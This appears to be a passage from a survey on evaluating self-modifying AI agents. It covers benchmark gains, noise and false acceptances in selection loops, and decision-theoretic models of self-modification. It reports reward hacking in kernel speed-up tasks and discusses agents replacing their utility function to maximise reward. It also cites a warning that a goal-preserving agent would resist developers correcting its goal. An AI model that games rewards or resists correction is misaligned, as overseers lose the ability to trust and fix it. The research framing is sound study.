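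The horizon can also miss improvements that a self-modifying agent makes to its own efficiency. Suppose the agent in the example above makes itself five times cheaper to run and now finds its 1.2% for $200. People would still need $3,000 to match it, so its horizon does not change. For an agent that quickly runs out of ideas, the horizon depends almost entirely on how far the agent gets, so a rewrite like V1 has little or no effect on it. METR also describes a measure that would reflect such a rewrite. An agent's "cost saving" is what people would have spent to get as far as the agent does before switching to people becomes cheaper, minus what the agent spent. In the example, the rewrite raises the cost saving from $2,000 to $2,800. METR prefers the horizon because it is simpler to explain and statistically easier to estimate.

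The method works best when progress comes in many small steps that are easy to check, as it does in the speedrun. It also doesn't measure what people and AI achieve together, which may be more than either achieves alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such collaboration. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, each with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. That figure compares two AI models, so it does not show how people would have done without one.

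Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models in the July test, and stronger ones have appeared since. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The expenditure horizon will eventually run into the same problem. It depends on people overtaking the agent at some budget, so it will no longer exist once an agent does better at every budget. METR suggests that researchers could then report how much the agent has to spend for each further 1%, as they now do for people.

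## Task scores and the gains that chance produces

During development of most self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026, a script runs each version on a set of tasks, averages the results, and favours the versions with the highest averages. This requires no proofs, and a task score is easy to understand. But an average can hide losses on individual tasks, and picking the highest of many noisy averages produces apparent gains even if no version is better than the first.

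### The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two coding benchmarks, producing one new agent per round. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and automatic tests check the agent's fix. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Stronger agents attempted up to 200 tasks on SWE-bench and up to 50 on Polyglot.

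| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain on Polyglot shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5 when the team tested the best agent on the whole benchmark. The whole benchmark includes the 50 tasks that guided the run, so the gain on the remaining tasks was probably smaller. The last two rows are audits, because each agent was tested on a benchmark that its run had not used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is good evidence of a real improvement. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

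The language models did not change during a run, so any real gain came from the code around them. One change gave the agent finer control over viewing and editing files. Another made it attempt a task several times and pick the best solution. Like V2 in the fictional example, an agent that makes extra attempts uses more computation, but this does not lower its score as long as it finishes within its time limit.

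The changes also helped when the agent used a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the run, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

### What an average hides

An average gives every task a weight, even if nobody has thought about what the weights should be. Suppose a benchmark has 80 Python tasks and 20 tasks in other languages, and after a rewrite an agent solves ten more of the Python tasks but six fewer of the others. If all tasks count equally, the score rises by 4 points. But the agent has gained 12.5 points in Python and lost 30 in the other languages, so if each group counts for half, the score falls by almost 9 points.

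Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine mainly on Python tasks, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python than the one evolved on all languages, and worse at the rest. It still did much better than the starting agent in languages that were not used during the run.

A single task can also decide a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one agent configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on a family of tasks, and by 0.300 on one of them. If the family had five tasks, that one task would add 0.06 to the average lead, so the leading configuration would be slightly behind on average across the other four.

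Tasks that every version solves, or that no version solves, don't show which version is better. If V0 solves 50 of 100 tasks and 40 of the others are too hard for any version, no rewrite can gain more than 10 points. The score may then stay flat because the benchmark has no useful tasks left, even if the agent is still improving.

Losses are a particular concern over many rounds because each version inherits the changes made to the one before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an agent's growing collection of skills could make it worse at finding the right skill and at doing its tasks. Experimenters can reveal such damage by reporting which tasks each version gained and lost, as well as the average score.

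The choice of tasks matters even more when an agent can memorise them. V3, with its stored answers, solves 90% of the public tasks and 50% of fresh ones, while V2 solves 60% of both. Mixing some fresh tasks into the benchmark may not reverse the ranking. With equal numbers of public and fresh tasks, V3 would solve 70% and V2 60%. V2 scores higher only when more than three quarters of the tasks are fresh.

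### AIDE²: hidden grades and fixed budgets

In AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built, the agent under test is a research agent. It receives a codebase and a metric to improve, such as a model's accuracy, and tries one change after another. It sees a public score for each attempt and stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers model fees and running its code. It then submits one solution, which a script scores on the hidden data. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores over all the tasks, each run several times to reduce noise. The tasks involve training models, finding good solutions to difficult optimisation puzzles, and improving the code around language models.

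With a fixed budget, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more, but a rewrite like V1 can raise it by making each step cheaper, so that the agent can afford more steps. The final agent benefited from this because its prompts included a short summary of its attempts, while the starting agent's included the full history. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically 7 to 50 times smaller than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark.

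The main run lasted eight days. A research agent proposed the rewrites using Claude Opus 4.7. People at the company Weco AI had developed this agent over two years. The agents under test all used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four proposals.

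Using private scores affected which rewrites the loop kept. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current version on public scores, so a loop that used only public scores would have chosen them over the current version.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on benchmarks that had no influence on the run. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains problems from research codebases. The WeatherBench 2 task, which is unlike anything in the run, is to improve the core of a weather forecasting model. Higher scores are better on every benchmark. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how far an average is likely to be off by chance.

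| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

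The final agent beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and on the first three the lead is at least three times its standard error. The final agent also clearly beats the human-built agent on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences between the final and human-built agents are small enough to be chance. The final agent's lead over the human-built agent is large on WeatherBench 2, but that benchmark consists of one task with three runs per agent. Version 85 clearly beats version 47 only on ALE-Bench.

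The new code can raise scores as much as switching to a better model. With $20 per run, the final agent scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench using Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1,796 using the much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, the new code made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

Some of the changes the loop kept have little to do with better research. The final agent has a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the held-out runs, the rule had never changed the agent's choice. The agent also contains a patch for a fault in one task's hidden scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any one failed. The patch is sensible, but it could raise that task's score without improving the solutions, so part of the rise to 0.778 may come from the patch.

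### Less reward hacking, and an inconclusive test

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, using a kind of task that the run did not include. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that do calculations on a GPU, and saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The team then put the kernels into programs that train real models. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster on its own but either crashed in training or lost over half of its speed-up there.

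This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the starting agent, 39% for version 47, 32% for version 85 (the final agent) and 39% for the human-built agent. The loop never selected directly for a lower rate. One possible cause of the drop is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions because the real score comes from hidden data. The 7-point difference between the final agent and the human-built one is only about three kernels, so it could easily be luck. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine kernels and harder to dismiss as luck. The measure also counts kernels that slow down in training without any deliberate exploitation of the speed test.

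Finally, the team tested whether version 47 was better at improving agents than the human-built agent that had produced it. Each proposed the changes in three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-built agent. Grades approached their final level after about 20 steps with version 47 and about 40 with the human-built agent, but individual runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

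### How much a score changes when nothing else does

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how noisy agent benchmarks are by running each of 12 agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The 12 agents combined three language models with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run is from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Setting the randomness to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change a word. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions.

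A single percentage can therefore hide a lot of inconsistency. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. A rewrite that made this agent more consistent could be useful without raising its average.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be entirely noise. Scores in self-editing loops are often noisier, because the loops test versions on fewer than 500 tasks to save money. Other things being equal, a benchmark with a tenth as many tasks has about three times the noise.

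### A loop that never improves anything

Noise does more damage when a loop picks the best of many scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens in the extreme case where every proposal is exactly as good as the starting version. The development score of a version $c$ is

$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c),$$

where $u(c)$ is its true ability and $e(c)$ is a random error. The loop scores the starting version once, then scores $N$ proposals and accepts each one that beats the current version's score. Since all the versions have the same $u$, only the errors differ.

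After $i$ scores, including the starting version's, each of them is equally likely to be the highest so far. The latest is the highest with probability $1/i$, and in that case the loop accepts it. The first proposal is the second score, so it has a 1/2 chance of acceptance. The next has a 1/3 chance, and the 99th has a 1/100 chance. The expected number of acceptances from 99 proposals is the sum of these chances:

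$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2.$$

The final version is the one with the most favorable of 100 errors. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of 100 is on average $2.51\sigma$ above the mean. The starting version's error is on average at the mean, so the development score will appear to rise by an average of $2.51\sigma$.

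With a noise of 2 points, that is a rise of about 5 points. If V0 truly solves 50% of its tasks and so does every rewrite, a loop that tries 99 rewrites can expect to accept about four of them and to finish with a reported score of about 55%. The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop tries:

| Proposals, none of them better | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain with a noise of 2 points |
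|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.1 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points |
| 999 | 6.5 | 6.5 points |

The loop also accepts new versions less and less often, which looks like the diminishing returns expected from a loop that really works. An audit would reveal that the gains came from chance. The expected audited gain is zero, because a version's luck during development does not carry over to the audit.

Chen and colleagues assume that the development errors are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, and that the audit's errors average zero for every version. Real loops break these assumptions. All the versions usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, which shrinks the false gain. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. Many real rewrites are also worse than the current version, so they need larger lucky errors to be accepted.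 But an improver that reads the results can learn to write changes that suit those tasks, which adds false gains that the calculation leaves out. The figures of 4.2 and $2.51\sigma$ are therefore reference points, and a real loop's false gain can be smaller or larger.

### Could luck explain the published gains?

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much luck could have contributed to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 24-point gain on 50 Polyglot tasks. If every version had an independent 14% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 5 points, and the best of 81 scores would be about 12 points above 14%. Luck could therefore account for half of the gain. The 16.5-point gain on the whole benchmark, and the similar gain by an agent evolved on other tasks, are much harder to explain by luck.

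The seven acceptances in AIDE²'s main run are very weak evidence of progress. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 99 worthless proposals would have about an 11% chance of producing seven or more acceptances. The three runs had seven, two and four acceptances, an average of 4.3, which is close to the 4.2 expected from chance alone.

The rise in the grade is better evidence, but not conclusive. Chance would produce an expected rise of 0.075 if the grades had a standard deviation of 0.030. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within noise, but that doesn't establish whether the noise is as large as 0.030. They also warn that a single false acceptance can derail the later search, because the next rewrites all build on it.

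The held-out benchmarks are much stronger evidence because they played no part in choosing version 85. If that version had only been lucky during the run, it should have done about as well as the starting agent on new tasks. Instead, it scored 254 points higher on ALE-Bench, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. Because the tested versions all come from one run, the results show that version 85 is a better agent, but not how often another run of AIDE² would produce one as good.

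### Fresh tasks and reruns

Testing on fresh tasks guards against both luck and changes that only suit the development tasks. Gains often shrink in these tests. Chen and colleagues' collected cases include the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent whose accuracy on its 60 development tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The same scaffold gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. In tests of RRSI, a method that restrains the changes a loop can make to a scaffold, a version evolved without those restraints had the highest development score, but its average on unfamiliar tasks was within a point of the original scaffold's.

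Rerunning the winner on the same tasks takes fewer resources, but it corrects only for luck. Athanor's developers reran 23 of their system's best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as expected if luck had helped those candidates win.

A loop can also run every candidate several times before it chooses. Averaging four runs of each candidate halves the noise, which would cut the false gain in the example from 5 points to 2.5, but it takes four times as many runs. Small differences take many runs to detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level requires about nine runs of each version. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before the experiment.

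Repeating the whole loop from the start is the only way to learn how reliably it produces gains. Doing so can be very expensive, and most published studies of self-improving systems report a single run or don't state the number of runs.

### Null controls

A null control measures the false gain directly. The experimenter runs the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. For example, they could submit 99 exact copies of V0 and record the highest score. If the best copy gets 55%, a real run that ends at 56% is almost no evidence of improvement.

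This test uses the loop's own tasks and grader, so unlike the formula, it doesn't require errors to be independent or normally distributed. Copies of V0 can't adapt to the tasks, and neither can an improver that receives shuffled feedback. A null control therefore shows how much gain selection alone can produce, and fresh tasks are still necessary to detect changes that help only on the development set.

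### Promotion rules that allow for noise

Another option is to accept a candidate only if chance alone would rarely produce so large a lead. A standard test at the 5% level is not strict enough for a long run. If 99 worthless rewrites each had an independent 5% chance of passing, about five would pass.

The problem gets worse when the loop reuses the same tasks, since later candidates can adapt to earlier results. Two methods developed outside self-improvement research address this problem. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. It compares a result on the training data with the result on hidden data, and reveals information about the hidden data only if the two differ noticeably, with some random noise added. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for public leaderboards, releases a new score only when it significantly improves on the previous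 best.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, adapted this approach to self-improving agents. Their rule, REUSE, works as follows:

1. The experimenter sets aside a fixed set of test tasks that played no part in development, and chooses an error budget for the whole run, such as 5%.
2. In each round, the improver proposes one or more candidates, using other data.
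3. REUSE compares each candidate with the current version and looks only at the tasks that one of them solves and the other doesn't. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average. If it wins 30 out of 40, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 0.001.
4. REUSE accepts the candidate only if this probability is below a threshold. If several candidates pass, it accepts the one with the largest gain.
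5. The improver learns which candidate REUSE accepted, if any, but receives no scores.

Step 5 makes the guarantee possible. With one candidate per round, ten rounds can produce at most $2^{10}$ = 1,024 different sequences of yes and no. The improver knows nothing else about the test tasks, so each sequence leads to a particular next candidate that does not otherwise depend on them. REUSE can therefore divide its error budget among all the comparisons that could ever arise. If there are $K$ candidates per round and the loop has accepted $p$ so far, each candidate in round $t$ receives

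$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p} K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the total budget and $\binom{t-1}{p}$ is the number of ways in which the $p$ acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every change that REUSE accepts during the whole run is a true improvement.

The drawback is that REUSE's threshold soon becomes extremely strict. With one candidate per round and a 5% budget, the threshold is 0.0125 for the first candidate and about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a candidate in round 100, after five acceptances. At that later threshold, if the new and old versions differed on 40 tasks of a 500-task benchmark, REUSE would reject the new version even if it won all 40, a gain of 8 points. Sun and colleagues prove that a comparable increase in strictness is unavoidable for a certain class of rules.

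They tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. The team measured true improvement on 50,000 separate examples and counted an acceptance as false if the program did not improve on them. These are the results of 30 runs per rule with 2,000 test examples:

| Rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | Final true gain (points) |
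|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Selection in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% evenly among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Almost one in five changes accepted by the simplest rule did not help, while REUSE made no false acceptances. But the final programs were equally good. The false acceptances did little lasting harm here because the loop went on to find real improvements. With 10,000 test examples, both rules again ended with the same gain, 7.19 points. In this experiment, the advantage of REUSE was a trustworthy record of changes.

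Sun and colleagues have not yet tested REUSE on coding agents, where each test task can cost dollars and a benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks. It is also uncertain how serious adaptation is in practice. Sun and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, note that years of reusing the image benchmark ImageNet and public competitions caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. That is reassuring for a loop that receives only final scores, but less so for agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which read detailed logs of their own attempts before deciding what to change.

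## Measuring whether self-modification makes an agent more rational

An agent can solve more tasks without making better use of what it has. Measuring its rationality means comparing its expected utility with the best that any program could achieve on the same machine with the same information, as in bounded optimality. The difference is the agent's loss:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi') - U(\pi).$$

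Here $U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of agent $\pi$, and $\pi'$ ranges over the programs the machine can run. A loss of zero means none of them would do better than $\pi$.

Suppose V0 solves 50 tasks and the best program for its computer would solve 80, so V0's loss is 30. V0 then moves to a computer with more memory, where it solves 60, but the best program for that computer would solve 95. V0 is now more capable, but its loss has risen to 35.

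As with bounded optimality, nobody can calculate the loss of a realistic agent, but changes in the loss are easier to measure. If two versions have the same resources, the best achievable value is the same for both, so the loss falls by exactly as much as expected utility rises. This comparison requires judging both versions by the same utility function, but a self-modifying agent may replace its utility function.

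### Whose utility function?

Suppose V0's utility function counts correct answers, while that of V4, a new rewrite, counts all answers, right or wrong. V0 answers 70 of 100 tasks and gets 50 right. V4 answers all 100, mostly by guessing, and gets 20 right. On their computer, the best program by V0's utility function could get 80 right, and the best by V4's could answer all 100.

| Version | Correct answers | Loss by the old function | Answers given | Loss by the new function |
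|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| V4 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

By the new utility function, the rewrite eliminated the loss. By the old one, it doubled the loss. Both calculations are correct.

The old function may be wrong. If users wanted quick guesses all along and the developers gave V0 the wrong goal, V4 is an improvement. Before the run begins, an experimenter can choose a function that represents what people want from the agent, then apply it to every version.

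### Three ways to value the future

An agent considering a rewrite also has to use some utility function to evaluate the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of doing so. At each step in its model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the highest possible total is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

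One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that good play earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and careless play earns 0.1. Every move has the same utility under the new function, so the agent plays carelessly.

- A **hedonistic** agent evaluates each future step by the utility function it will have then.
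- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions whatever it rewrites.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the rewritten agent will act.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5.0 | 10.0 | Replaces it |
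| Ignorant | 5.0 | 5.0 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5.0 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of one last good move, worth 0.5, and careless play from then on, worth $0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 0.9$.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function $u_1$, with correct predictions of the effects of rewriting:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} u_1(h_k)\right],$$

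where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$. By this measure, replacing the function is worth 1.4 whichever agent does it. They prove that a hedonistic agent can always do best, by its own standard, by switching to the function that returns 1. An ignorant agent has no reason to seek out a harmful rewrite but none to avoid one either, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy that it actually adopts also chooses optimally by $u_1$.

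The paper acknowledges that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the quantity that defines performance. The theorem also shows that this agent stays safe however it breaks ties between equally good rewrites. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The Gödel machine's proof rule, like the realistic agent, relies on the present utility function.

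The theorem assumes an agent that already chooses perfectly, so no rewrite can improve its choices. It could still adopt a change like V1, which saves computation without changing behaviour. The agent would protect a badly chosen utility function as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would resist developers who tried to correct its goal. If its utility function was supposed to change as it learned more about what people want, it would prefer to rewrite itself to stop the learning.

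### The simpleton gambit

An agent that uses its present utility function may still have a reason to cripple itself, as the simpleton gambit shows. Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the gambit in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* to compare agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The wiki article *Simpleton Gambit* defines it as an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, provided the agent modifies itself so that it can only take some default action from then on. If the agent accepts but was mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

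Suppose the chess agent can get a utility of 5 by playing on, or accept an offer of 10 for becoming a simpleton. If the offer is false, the agent becomes a simpleton and gets 0. The expected utility of accepting is $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the offer is genuine, so the agent should accept if $p$ is above 0.5. With $p = 0.9$, accepting is clearly right by the agent's utility function, yet one time in ten the agent becomes a simpleton and gets nothing. The outcome of a single rewrite is therefore poor evidence of whether the decision to accept it was rational.

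The gambit also shows how an agent can lower its loss without improving. If the rewrite permanently destroys the agent's other options, the default action is the best one left, and the agent's loss is zero from then on. To prevent this, an experimenter has to calculate the loss from just before the rewrite and treat the rewrite as one of the agent's choices.

Avoiding all change isn't a sign of rationality either. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that can set its own reward signal but loses all reward if the environment turns it into a simpleton. The best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. An agent with that goal would reject every rewrite, including V1.

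### When the agent is slightly imperfect

No real agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds four kinds of imperfection to the model from Everitt and colleagues. For each one, it calculates the agent's worst-case loss out of the value still attainable at step $t$. The last column uses a correct discount factor of 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10. The error $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and the impatient agent uses a discount factor of 0.89.

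| Imperfection | Definition | Worst-case loss at step $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Expected total utility at the start is within $\epsilon$ of the best | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | Utility at each step is off by at most $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
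| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities of what happens next are off by at most $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Impatience | Discount factor $\gamma$ is below the correct one, $\gamma_*$ | about $\frac{2\gamma_*^{h}-1}{1-\gamma_*}$ | 0.69 |

In the last formula, $h$ is the number of steps it takes for the agent's discounting to halve the weight of future utility, which is about six for a discount factor of 0.89. Suppose the agent can have either full utility for $h$ steps and then nothing, or nothing for $h$ steps and then full utility forever. The agent values these options equally, so it may choose the first, although a more patient agent would strongly prefer the second.

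Imperfect choices are the least harmful of the four at first and the most harmful by the end. The possible loss grows by a factor of $1/0.9$, or 11%, per step. It is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, and about 1 at step 45, and from step 67 on the agent can lose everything.

Discounting causes this growth. At step 1, a loss at step $t$ counts for only $0.9^{t-1}$ of its size. For step 67 that is less than a thousandth, so losing all 10 units from then on reduces the agent's value at step 1 by only 0.0096, which is within the allowed error of 0.01. An agent that makes slightly imperfect choices could therefore adopt a rewrite that performs perfectly for 66 steps and does nothing useful after that.

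The same kind of agent would be safe if it couldn't modify itself. If its fixed policy comes within 0.01 of the best in every situation, it still loses at most 0.01 from step 67 onward. An agent that can rewrite itself may be running a different program by step 67. That program only had to look acceptable when judged from step 1, when its failures were far in the future.

The other three imperfections don't build up in this way, because an agent with a slightly wrong utility function, beliefs or discount factor still chooses perfectly by those standards. At every step, it rejects any successor that would do worse by its current standards. Its mistakes continue but never get worse, and the bounds are the same as for an agent that cannot modify itself. If an agent has all four imperfections, its worst-case loss is at most the sum of the four bounds, and only the first bound grows with time.

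Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent would deteriorate. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that its errors have a fixed maximum size. A real agent's errors might be mostly tiny and occasionally huge. Anyone who truly cares 10% less about each successive step has lost only 0.01. But designers often discount because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and then the later losses matter in full. Discounting less delays the problem. With a factor of 0.99, the possible loss takes 918 steps to become total.

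An experimenter who runs a short test on each new version could find nothing wrong until step 67. Keeping the original version helps because, whenever the original policy would still come within $\epsilon$ of the best, restoring it can lose at most $\epsilon$ and may recover a great deal.

### Do self-improving agents become rational?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2007 that self-improving agents will discover and remove their own irrationalities, and so come closer to the ideal decision-maker of economic theory. An irrational habit leaves an agent worse off by its own utility function. If the agent can recognize this and edit its own code, it has a reason to remove the habit.

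The AI researcher David Krueger named this idea and questioned it in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). One reply to his post supports the idea with the example of an agent that is perfectly rational, except that its code makes it certain that 51 is prime, whatever the evidence. When the agent writes a successor, it has no reason to build this belief in, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover such a simple fact. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so it doesn't share the error.

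Krueger suspects that the process has limits. A program that learns to classify images could reach 100% accuracy by changing the test data to contain only one kind of image. In his experience, typical learning algorithms don't do this even when they can. More training makes them better at classifying, but it doesn't make them pursue accuracy by every available means. Designers can also build in short-sightedness or a flawed model of the world.

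He compares self-improvement to counting. Someone who keeps adding 1 eventually passes any whole number but never reaches infinity. Similarly, an agent might keep becoming more rational without ever crossing a certain boundary, and only an agent that started beyond the boundary could go further.

Krueger also sees arguments that agents may become more rational. Rational agents may outcompete others, although he finds this argument weak because people seem highly irrational. Training on sufficiently complex tasks may produce a goal-directed process inside a system, because that is the simplest way to do the tasks. Random changes followed by selection might also carry an agent across a boundary it would never cross deliberately. Another reply is that a safety plan that depends on agents staying irrational needs strong evidence that they will.

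The four imperfections suggest where Omohundro's argument works. An impatient agent has no reason to become more patient, because by its own discounting a patient successor would give up too much now for too little later. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function would keep it for the same reason. Wrong beliefs may disappear, as in the example of 51. An agent that chooses badly has a reason to fix this, but it must choose the fix with the same poor judgement. Self-improvement is therefore most likely to remove errors that the agent can recognise as harmful by its present standards, which may not be the errors people most want removed.

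Paul Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, worries less about the agent's judgement. He argues that the value of a proposed successor is one more quantity for the agent to estimate. An agent that shares our values and estimates as well as we do won't predictably overrate or underrate a successor, so it will take the right amount of care. He adds that ten rewrites that each improve performance by 30% would together raise it to more than 13 times the original, so there may be few enough major changes for old versions to watch each new one at work. In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, a single rewrite does the damage, which stays invisible for a long time. Watching the successor would help only if the old version watched for long enough or could work out what the new code would do later.

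### Testing for coherent preferences

All of this assumes that the agent has a utility function. One can test part of that assumption without knowing the function. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If an agent's preferences among a finite set of options are transitive and it can compare every pair, one can give each option a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. If the preferences form a cycle, no such numbers exist.

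A cycle can also cost the agent money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any option for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 for C, another for B, and a third to get A back. It now has what it started with and $3 less. Economists call this a money pump.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a test has to allow for some randomness. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The team used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first word, before any reasoning, and applied three standards:

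| Standard | Sets that met it (of 60) |
|---|---|
| One ranking, which at least half of the choices on every pair follow | 36 |
| One ranking, which at least 90% of the choices on every pair follow | 8 |
| A random mixture of different transitive rankings | 13 |

36 out of 60 is far more order than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise how weak and unstable the rankings are. If a coin flip decided which of two principles usually won, only about one set in 400 would meet the first standard. More worryingly, reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. If an agent's preference depends on which option comes first, its choice between keeping and replacing its code may also depend on their order.

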